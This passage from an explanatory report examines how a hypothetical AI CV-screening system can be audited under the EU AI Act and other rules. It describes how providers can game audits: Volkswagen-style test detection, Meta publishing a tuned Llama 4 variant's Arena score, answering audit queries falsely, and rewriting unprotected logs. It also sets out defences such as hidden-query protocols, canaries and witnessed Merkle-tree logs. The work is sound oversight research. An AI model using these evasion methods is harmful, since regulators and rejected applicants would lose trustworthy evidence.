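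Under the Act, providers cannot choose their assessor in two cases. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body. The 2026 amendments add a second case, for systems supervised by the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit for AI. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly, but the provider still pays the body directly.

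### What the authorities can reach

National market surveillance authorities, which also police ordinary products, can investigate the CV system after its release. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. To get the source code, an authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and have either exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Article 21 requires providers to give access to the logs they control when an authority makes a reasoned request.

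The AI Office supervises the CV system instead if the provider also built the general-purpose model underneath it, or if the system forms part of a very large online platform. The 2026 amendments spell out the AI Office's powers in detail:

- Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal books and premises during an inspection.
- It may order a company to explain its system and to retain all the data and documents needed for an assessment.
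- It may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it.
- It may impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or withholds information that it has formally ordered.

These powers are far stronger than any METR or Apollo Research has negotiated with an AI company. But an inspector copies the records as they stand on the day of the visit, including any scores an administrator has already altered. A seal or retention order only prevents later changes.

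The original Act let public bodies that enforce equality law request documents directly from the company. Under the amendments, they must instead ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the provider or the employer if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

### What the log must contain and who keeps it

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the employer monitor the system in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces against a database. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database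 searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no comparable list for hiring systems, so a provider has to work out for itself whether "relevant" events include an early filter discarding an applicant, and whether the log should name the recruiter who supposedly reviewed a rejection.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs "to the extent such logs are under their control" (quoted from *Article 19*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text). The provider must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the employer for logs under the employer's control. In the CV example, the logs are on the provider's servers, so the employer may have no logs to keep.

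Six months is a short time to keep logs from a hiring system. If applications arrive evenly through the year and the provider keeps only the minimum, a monitor who arrives on 31 December finds records of about 50,000 of the 100,000 applicants. If the system rejects an applicant in March and the applicant complains in October, the provider may already have deleted the record. The provider could argue that it met the minimum, and the applicant could argue that six months does not suit a system whose decisions people challenge later. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, so the documentation can outlast the logs by more than nine years.

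Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not require that the log's keeper be unable to alter it. Ghanem and Al-Bander point this out about Article 12, and the 2026 amendments left all three articles unchanged. Article 15 requires protection against tampering, but only by unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses in the system, which does not cover the provider's own administrator. A provider that gives authorities a doctored log can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the authority must first detect the alteration, and the Act does not require the kind of log that would help it do so.

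Technical standards could fill the gap only in part. Standards bodies have been drafting one on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, to support Article 12. Once the EU officially adopts such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. But standards are voluntary, so even one that required tamper-evident logs would not bind providers that meet Article 12 in another way. Assessors may ask for such logs anyway. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into practical checks, one of which is that the system records its actions in tamper-evident logs. That check comes from a professional manual for auditors rather than from the Act.

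Data protection law sometimes obliges a company to correct or erase personal data, which gives lawmakers a reason to hesitate before requiring logs that nobody can change. A tamper-evident log avoids most of this conflict because it can allow a correction while leaving a visible trace of it.

### When the duties begin

The CV provider does not yet have to meet any of these logging duties. The European Union's amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, which many guides still give, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and some member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

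Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If the provider first sells version 4.1 of the CV system in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to that version only after a significant change to its design. The provider may keep selling the unchanged version to new employers in 2029 without meeting the logging rules. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030. Hiring software changes often, so the exception may not last long for most products, but it gives a provider a reason to describe each update as minor.

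### The same two questions under other rules

Other rules for AI and online services put more effort into the independence of the assessor than into the evidence.

| Rules | Who chooses the assessor | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | Nobody, since the provider assesses itself | The provider, and the employer for logs it controls |
| AI Act, notified body | Usually the provider, from approved bodies | The provider, which must open data and, as a last resort, the model |
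| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform, which must open its data and premises |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The company that wants a certificate | The company |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer and its vendor |
| California's 2026 laws | Companies contract with evaluators | Companies, with standards for an adequate audit still under study |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The model's developer | Mostly the developer |

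The Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules on auditors' financial independence. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The platform must answer questions and may not obstruct the audit, but the auditor still depends on data that the platform produces. Under the amended AI Act, these audits are one of the first places regulators look when AI is part of such a platform, so they could matter for a CV screener inside a large professional network.

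ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify a company's management of AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that it regulates the certifier's impartiality but not who could have altered the evidence. The certificate also covers the company's procedures rather than the CV system itself, so it provides little information about any particular rejection.

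New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools. It does not count an auditor as independent if the auditor helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or has an employment relationship with or financial interest in the employer or the vendor during the audit. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally from records of the tool's actual use. The city's rules do not set a pass mark. They also do not require anyone to protect those records from the vendor that supplies them, so an honest auditor working from altered records would still satisfy the law.

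California has focused on who the evaluators are. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether companies building the most powerful systems should have to host embedded evaluators.

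The EU's Code of Practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search found no suitable evaluator. After release, they agree to give some outside evaluators free access for testing and not to retaliate against those who follow the agreed conditions. The code is voluntary and has limited legal force. The exception for a failed search is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it relies on a search that the developer runs.

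### Why lawmakers chose self-assessment

The AI Act's preamble attributes the choice partly to professional certifiers' limited experience outside product safety. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. That expertise is still scarce. The 2026 amendments let bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess AI in those products for a further 18 months before they must apply separately for approval under the AI Act, provided that their independence and competence have already been checked.

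Cost is a weaker reason not to require outside assessment. The Commission estimated in 2021 that verifying a high-risk system would cost €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of a typical system's price of about €170,000. The burden would be greater for a small company that sells a cheap tool and updates it often, and a shortage of assessors would raise the price. Even so, the estimate gives no reason to think that outside assessment would be ruinous for most providers.

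The Act also follows a tradition in European product law, under which manufacturers declare that most ordinary products meet the rules and outsiders examine the more dangerous ones. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) interpreted the original proposal as, in effect, a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. They thought it a good starting point but wanted stronger institutional safeguards where providers check themselves. The Act lets the Commission move hiring systems to the notified-body route after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors exist. However, the evidence it needs about internal control will come mostly from providers.

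Product law works partly because inspectors can test products without the manufacturer's involvement. An inspector can buy a toaster in a shop, under a false name if necessary, and test it in a separate laboratory. The CV system stays on the provider's servers, so even an inspector who buys an account under a false name sends every test CV to the company under investigation.

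## Testing a system whose owner can recognise the test

Testing a product in a separate laboratory does not always work either. From model years 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to a violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It could recognise the test from these readings because a car being tested follows a fixed speed schedule on rollers and nobody steers. When it detected the test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.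 Nearly half a million cars had the software, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress.

More laboratory tests would have kept producing clean results, because each one repeated the conditions that Volkswagen's software looked for. In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in diesel cars and measured the exhaust while driving. Two Volkswagens that met the limits on laboratory rollers exceeded them many times over on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels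 without an explanation. EPA then told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such devices, as Fleet Maintenance reported in *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

The researchers succeeded because they owned the instruments, and because the software could not tell from an ordinary road that anyone was measuring. The nearest equivalent for the CV system is to send invented CVs through an ordinary employer's account. But the provider can easily spot an account that opened last week and submits 400 CVs in an afternoon, many of them identical except for the name. A monitor can spread its CVs over many accounts and several weeks, which helps because a company can manipulate its answers more easily when it sees all the questions before answering any, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior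 Knowledge*. But they also write that current practice requires auditors to notify a company before an audit, and a company that expects test queries can look out for them.

### Model variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Companies advertise their scores, and customers use them to choose a model.

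In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena ranking, which put Maverick in second place, and attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta had tuned this version for conversation and that it was not the one the public could download. The downloadable version later came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

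Unlike Volkswagen, Meta had disclosed the difference, though only in small print, and had broken no explicit rule. LMArena, which runs the ranking, tightened its policies and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on the ranking. A Meta vice-president denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had little to do with Meta's language models by then, so he may not have seen this first-hand.

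*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on LMArena's main ranking before the Llama 4 release. LMArena let companies test variants privately and publish only their chosen variant's score. To measure the advantage this gives, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores will, on average, make its model look better than it is, even if the two models are identical.

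LMArena disputes how much private testing raises a company's score. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. It puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also says that any company may test variants under a policy published in March 2024. LMArena is right to object to the study's simulation, where the gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also states the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, as they acknowledge.

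But a company that keeps only its best result exploits noise of this size. The margin of error on the lower-scoring copy was about 21 points either way. If 27 identical models each had that margin, and if it is the usual 95% interval, the luckiest would score about 20 points above the true level on average. When a company has tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena marks its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. The new votes correct for luck, but they would not have corrected Maverick's score, because they would have measured the tuned version more precisely while the public downloaded the other one.

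A company can also prepare for the test without recognising individual questions. Companies that run their own models for Chatbot Arena receive every question that visitors put to those models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Chatbot Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a gain largely limited to Arena's kind of question is hard to explain except by practice.

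### The audit as a game

Researchers describe this kind of cheating as a game with three moves. The auditor sends a set of queries, S. The company answers with a model that passes. Then it deploys a different model. In the CV example, a model h takes a CV and returns 1 for "shortlist" or 0 for "reject", and the auditor wants to know the gap

gap(h) = (share of women whom h shortlists) − (share of men whom h shortlists).

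The provider passes if the gap on S is within a tolerance, say 0.05 in either direction.

If the provider could deploy any model after the audit, its answers on S would reveal nothing about the deployed model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the game that constrains the provider. The auditor keeps the answers and can send the same CVs again later, so the deployed model must agree with the audited one on every CV in S, but it may differ on all others. The provider must also declare in advance what type of model it uses, such as decision trees of a certain depth.

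Under these rules, an audit is manipulation-proof if it meets two conditions from Yan and Zhang (2022). First, the auditor's estimate of the gap must be close to the true gap over all applicants. Second, any two models of the declared type that agree with the answers on S must have nearly the same true gap. The largest difference in gap between two such models is called the diameter. It ranges from 0, where the answers on S leave the provider no room to change the gap, to 2, where the provider could switch from shortlisting only women to shortlisting only men.

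If a provider declares a very simple model, a few answers can determine all the others. Suppose it declares that its system shortlists everyone with at least k full years of experience. If the system rejects a CV with four years and accepts one with five, then k is five. Two well-chosen questions then settle 100,000 decisions, because the provider cannot change its answer on any other CV without contradicting itself.

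### Why flexible models are harder to audit

Now suppose that the declared type of model can produce any pattern of answers whatever. Each answer then binds the provider on that one CV and no other. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that the diameter in this case is

2 − (share of all women who are in S + share of all men who are in S).

If the CV system has 100,000 applicants, half of them women, and an auditor tests 500 women and 500 men, the audit covers 1% of each group. The diameter is then 2 − 0.02 = 1.98, so the audit has ruled out almost nothing about the model that the provider deploys next. Getting the diameter below 0.1 would take more than 95,000 queries. Random sampling is as good as any other strategy, since the diameter depends only on how many women and men the auditor tests.

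No real model is quite that flexible, but the researchers extended the result to models that can fit arbitrary answers on a limited sample and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large modern models can. They also tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees, with 500 combinations of settings, on data about students' exams, rearrest and income. Each audit covered 10% of the dataset. The more easily a model could fit random labels, the larger its diameter after the audit. The diameter came close to 2 for the most flexible models on the exam and income data, but the effect was weaker on the rearrest data.

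On the two larger datasets, the most accurate settings were fairly inflexible, so an honest company that wanted an accurate model would usually end up with one that is easy to audit. A dishonest company could choose the most flexible settings instead and lose less than 1% in accuracy in every case except trees and linear models on the exam data, which covered only 395 students.

The diameter of 1.98 is a worst case. Employers would soon notice a CV screener that shortlisted every man and no women, so the provider's real options are narrower than that figure would allow. The danger is a moderate change, such as a gap of 0.10 where the audit found 0.04, and with a diameter near 2 the audit cannot rule that out either. The experiments used small models on tabular data rather than language models that read CVs, although larger models should be even more flexible. The researchers conclude that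 regulators need more than the ability to send queries, or should require certificates that a company can compute and an outsider can check.

### Checking the answers against the auditor's own data

The provider in the 2024 game answers truthfully and changes its model later. It could instead keep one model throughout and give the auditor false answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a defence against this, in which the auditor uses what it already knows about the task.

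The auditor collects its own inputs and labels them with the answers it considers correct. It sends the inputs to the company, runs the usual fairness check on the answers, and counts how often they differ from its labels. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the company as dishonest. A company that flips answers to look fair will usually disagree with the labels more often, since its original answers were the most accurate it could give.

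The method assumes that an honest company always passes the second check, which requires the auditor's labels to be reasonably close to the truth. It also assumes that at least one fair model passes, since otherwise there would be no point in auditing. Most importantly, it assumes that the company does not know the labels. A company that knows them can provably always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public dataset is useless for this purpose. An auditor that reuses its dataset for several companies also takes a risk, because one leak makes it useless for all of them.

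The auditor's labels must also contain some unfairness. If they already give both groups equal rates, a company that equalises its own answers moves no further from them, and the calculated chance of catching it is zero. That chance rises towards certainty as the unfairness in the labels approaches the threshold. The exact figure assumes that the company's true model is equally likely to lie anywhere within the threshold, which is convenient but which an auditor could not verify.

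The researchers tested the method on census data from Minnesota, predicting whether someone has a job, and on photographs of celebrities, predicting attributes such as whether the person is smiling. To simulate manipulation, they applied four standard techniques for making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor sees. Without a detection threshold, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. With a threshold, the amount they could hide in the smiling task fell to zero as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 inputs. In the other cases the paper reports, some unfairness remained hidden however large the audit was.

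The smiling task is easy, so good models make few errors on it and the auditor can set a strict threshold. CV screening is very different, because the auditor would probably have to ask a panel of recruiters to label the CVs, and recruiters disagree with each other. As an invented example, suppose the auditor uses 1,000 CVs, half of them from women, and allows a model to disagree with the panel on up to 20% of the CVs. If the provider's honest model disagrees on 15%, the provider can change at least 50 answers without crossing the threshold. Using all 50 to shortlist women whom the model rejected would raise women's selection rate by 50/500, or 10 percentage points, which is enough to hide a large disparity.

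### Hiding the questions

Since the provider cheats by changing its answers to the audit questions, another defence is to stop it from learning which questions those are. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in 2026 does this by making the provider answer far more questions than the auditor will read. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching one entry from a database without revealing to the database's owner which entry it was. The protocol has five steps:

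1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of test inputs, the candidate set. Either of them can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or removals.
2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a commitment to the table, so that it cannot change an answer later without detection.
3. The auditor picks the audit set at random from the candidates. It includes a few "canaries", inputs whose true answers it has already obtained in some other way.
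4. The auditor fetches the answers for the audit set by private information retrieval.
5. The auditor checks a proof that the provider used the committed table, computes the gap between the groups and compares the canaries with their known answers.

As a simplified example of the retrieval in step 4, suppose the table holds four answers, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted so that it looks like random noise to the provider. The provider can calculate with these numbers without decrypting them, so it multiplies each one by the matching table entry and adds the results: 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. Only the auditor can decrypt the sum. Because the provider uses every entry in the table, its calculation doesn't reveal which one the auditor wanted. Practical versions arrange the table as a grid, which keeps the queries short.

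#### What hiding the questions can achieve

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers. The candidate set is the 100,000 people who applied last year, and the auditor reads the answers for 1,000 of them. To pass, the provider must falsify 10% of the answers that the auditor reads. Later, the monitor finds 50 applicants, randomly spread among the 100,000, who kept the email with their original decision, and compares each email with the answer in the provider's table. If a share f of the table is false, the probability that at least one of r such checks finds a mismatch is 1 − (1 − f)^r.

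| | Provider knows which 1,000 answers count | Provider does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it falsifies | 100 | About 10,000 |
| Share of the table that is false (f) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that 50 spot checks find a mismatch | About 5% | About 99.5% |
| Spot checks needed for a 95% chance | About 3,000 | 29 |

If the monitor could choose which applicants to check, it could check 50 of the 1,000 in the audit and catch the provider in either case. But the monitor has to rely on applicants who kept the email, and on average only one in a hundred of them will be among those 1,000.

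One mismatch should not count as proof of fraud, because honest records also contain errors. If 1% of the emails disagree with the table for innocent reasons, such as an update to the model between the decision and the audit, then 50 checks of an honest provider will find at least one mismatch about 39% of the time. A monitor that waits for three mismatches would wrongly accuse an honest provider in about 1.4% of audits and still catch a provider that falsified 10% of its records about nine times out of ten.

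#### The guarantee

Godinot and colleagues derive how many answers a provider has to change. Let d be the true gap, ε the tolerance, and n the size of the smaller group in the audit set. When the provider knows the audit set, it needs at least (d − ε) × n changes. When it does not, let N be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The following number of changes is then enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

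(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

The square root term in the formula is a safety margin. The provider does not know which sample the auditor will draw, so it has to overcorrect in case that sample looks worse than the whole candidate set. For example, suppose the audit set has 400 questions and the candidate set has 2,000, both evenly split, and the provider wants to hide an excess of 0.01 and pass 95% of the time. If it knows the audit questions, it changes 2 answers out of 400. If it doesn't, it has to change about 220 out of 2,000.

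The formula gives a sufficient number of changes, but a provider may get away with fewer. One that accepted even odds of failing could skip the safety margin and change about 10 answers out of 2,000, which is 0.5% of the table, the same share as 2 out of 400. Canaries inside the audit set would then catch it no more often than before. Hiding the questions therefore protects the audit in two ways. A provider that wants to be confident of passing has to overcorrect, and even one willing to risk failing has to spread its false answers across a table that outsiders can check elsewhere.

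The paper's experiments measure the first effect on seven combinations of dataset and protected group, using data on credit card defaults, rearrest (the COMPAS dataset) and hateful posts on Twitter. In each combination, the provider tries to hide half of its gap, and the canaries have an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

| Data and protected group | Answers changed, questions known | Answers changed, questions hidden | Detection with 50 canaries, known | Detection with 50 canaries, hidden |
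|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Rearrest, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changed answers rises about fourfold everywhere, but the candidate set was twice as large as the audit set, so the false share of the table only doubles. It doubles because the provider now erases its whole gap instead of half of it. The safety margin given by the formula was larger than the permitted gap in all seven cases, so the provider could not have been as sure of passing as it wanted, and the reported figures are the best it could do.

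For hateful posts, detection remains hopeless even with the questions hidden. The smallest language group was about 8% of the data and the gap was only 0.8 percentage points, so a handful of changes was enough. The researchers recommend drawing equal numbers from each group. An auditor of the CV system could easily do this for women and men, but it would be much harder for a small ethnic minority, which may have too few applicants.

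#### The cost and what remains unprotected

The cryptography takes little time or bandwidth. One query takes about 1 millisecond and 8 kilobytes on a table of 128 kilobytes, and about 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes on a table of 8 gigabytes, not counting a setup phase that the parties complete in advance. A yes-or-no answer for each of 100,000 applicants fits into the 128-kilobyte table, so fetching 1,000 of them would take about a second. Producing the answers takes much longer. At three seconds per CV on a single machine, the provider would need about 83 hours of computing for all 100,000, roughly as much as it spent screening the applicants in the first place. The provider does not have to change its model or show it to anyone, and the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

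The auditor still has to trust the provider quite a lot, though less than before. The candidate set must resemble the people who really apply, and a provider that helps to choose it has a reason to steer it towards CVs that its model handles fairly. The provider also sees the whole set and can falsify the answers for all of it. A stronger design would let the auditor encrypt its own CVs and have the provider run its model on them without reading them, so there would be no shared candidate set. But this requires an encrypted calculation for every layer of the model, instead of one for each query, and often changes to the model, so Godinot and colleagues treat their candidate-set design as a practical compromise.

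The committed table also may not match what the deployed system does, because the provider could have produced its answers with a different model from the one that screens applicants. The auditor can detect this only through the canaries, and good canaries are hard to obtain. Crowd workers could label them, but if the model disagrees with a crowd worker about a CV, the provider has not necessarily lied. The auditor could instead submit a few invented CVs through an ordinary account before the audit and record the decisions. The provider could then search its logs for every CV in the audit, find the few it had already scored and answer only those truthfully.

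Using last year's real applicants as the candidate set, as in the illustration above, removes that clue, because the provider has already scored all of them and does not know who kept the email. However, the auditor would see the details of up to 100,000 people who never agreed to take part, and would need enough applicants to come forward. An email also typically reports only the decision, so the provider could change scores without risk if they stayed on the same side of the cut-off. Queries and emails can show that a particular answer was false, but showing that the audited model is the deployed one takes a more direct check, such as trusted hardware or recomputing the decisions.

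## Logs that their owner cannot quietly rewrite

An email in an applicant's inbox is good evidence because the provider cannot change it. The provider's own log lacks this protection. If an administrator raises the warehouse applicant's score from 0.38 to 0.48 in an ordinary database and deletes the database's record of the change, the altered entry looks like any other. Engineers can make such changes detectable by adding a hash chain, a hash tree, a signature and countersignatures from outsiders. Each addition prevents something the log previously allowed.

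### A chain of hashes

Every entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If the rejection is entry 48,213, then entry 48,214 contains its hash. An administrator who changes the score also changes that entry's hash, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 48,214. Deleting an entry or swapping two of them also causes a mismatch. The technique comes from Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping, and Schneier and Kelsey later adapted it to logs on machines that an attacker might take over, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's *NovaFabric* (2026).

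However, an owner who holds the whole chain can repair it. The administrator changes the score, computes the entry's new hash, copies it into the next entry, computes that entry's hash, and so on to the end. This is quick. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) timed a similar job, and combining 100,000 records into a tree of hashes and signing the result took 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro chip. A monitor who first sees the chain at the end of the year will find nothing wrong. The repair fails only if someone outside the company kept one of the old hashes, because the new chain will not contain it.

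### A tree with a single root

Even a monitor who kept the chain's latest hash would need every later entry to check one record against it, which could mean tens of thousands of other people's applications. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. In the version that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the two kinds of hash are

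leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record) and node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right),

where H is the hash formula and ‖ joins two texts end to end. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

With eight records, the software computes the leaves h1 to h8, then h12, h34, h56 and h78, then h1234 and h5678, and finally the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the provider sends the record and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The monitor then does the following:

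1. It hashes record 3 to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root it already holds.

This is an inclusion proof, and it grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 1,048,576 records, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the CV system's 100,000 records, 17 hashes are enough.

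A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changing its earlier entries. Suppose the monitor holds the root for a log of six records, and the provider publishes a new root for eight. The provider sends h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor combines h1234 with h56 and should get the old root. It then combines h56 with h78, combines h1234 with the result, and should get the new root. If the provider has since altered record 3, no value of h1234 will fit both roots. For a log of 1,048,576 records, the proof has at most 21 hashes.

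### A signature on the root

The provider signs each root together with the number of records and the time, so it cannot later disown that version of the log. If the auditor and an applicant hold different signed roots for 60,000 records, anyone who compares them can see that the provider's key signed two versions.

When it makes a decision, the provider can also give the applicant a signed receipt in which it promises to put the record in the tree. The applicant can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the provider cannot produce one, the receipt is evidence that it dropped the record.

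But the provider can still sign two trees. It could show the applicant one with the true rejection and the auditor another in which the same person withdrew. Both trees pass every check, so the auditor and the applicant can detect the deception only by comparing roots.

### Witnesses

A witness makes that comparison for them. It stores the last root it signed for each log. When the provider publishes a new root, it sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns only if the proof shows that the new log begins with the old one. The witness never needs to read an application. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*, from a community of engineers who build such logs, describes how witnesses together ensure that all users see the same history.

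Suppose the CV log has five witnesses, perhaps a regulator, two universities, a trade union and a rival vendor, and monitors accept a root only if three of them have countersigned it. To maintain two conflicting versions, the provider needs six signatures, three on each, so at least one witness must sign both, and an honest one will refuse. If monitors required four signatures, the provider would have to corrupt at least three witnesses, but any two witnesses going offline would stop the log. Monitors must also check the dates on the countersignatures, or the provider could hide recent entries by showing an old root.

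A provider can publish its roots on a public blockchain instead of recruiting witnesses. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of this kind for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. They attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often a check detected the attack.

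| Attack | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Merkle tree | Tree with published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The figures for the chain and the unpublished tree apply only if the tamperer leaves the other stored hashes unchanged. An owner who recomputed them all would escape detection, so these two columns are weak evidence of how well either method guards against a dishonest provider.

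Publishing a root for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network that settles its accounts on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These are projections from measured usage and assumed prices. At the cheaper rate, the CV provider could publish a root every hour for about $20 a year. The provider can still change records added since the last root, and it may be tempted to publish late, so somebody has to check that roots appear on schedule.

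Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only where the parties have not agreed on a neutral outsider. An employer and a regulator could agree on one, such as a timestamping service. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording AI agents' actions, aims to use "qualified" timestamps from approved providers. EU law presumes that data with such a timestamp are intact, which would help in a lawsuit.

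### What happened with website certificates

The largest test of these ideas has been on the web. A browser accepts a site's encryption key because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the key to the site's name. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs in which anyone can look for certificates that a site's owner never requested.

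Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it carries signed receipts from at least two logs, so a certificate authority has to log its certificates if it wants those browsers to accept them. Nothing comparable forces the provider of a CV-screening system to log a rejection, because the rejection takes effect without a receipt.

In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that checks the logs, credits Certificate Transparency with exposing several untrustworthy authorities. Before it existed, false certificates usually went unnoticed. But Laurie and colleagues concede that a log in the original design could show different clients different versions, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Witnesses are meant to fill this gap.

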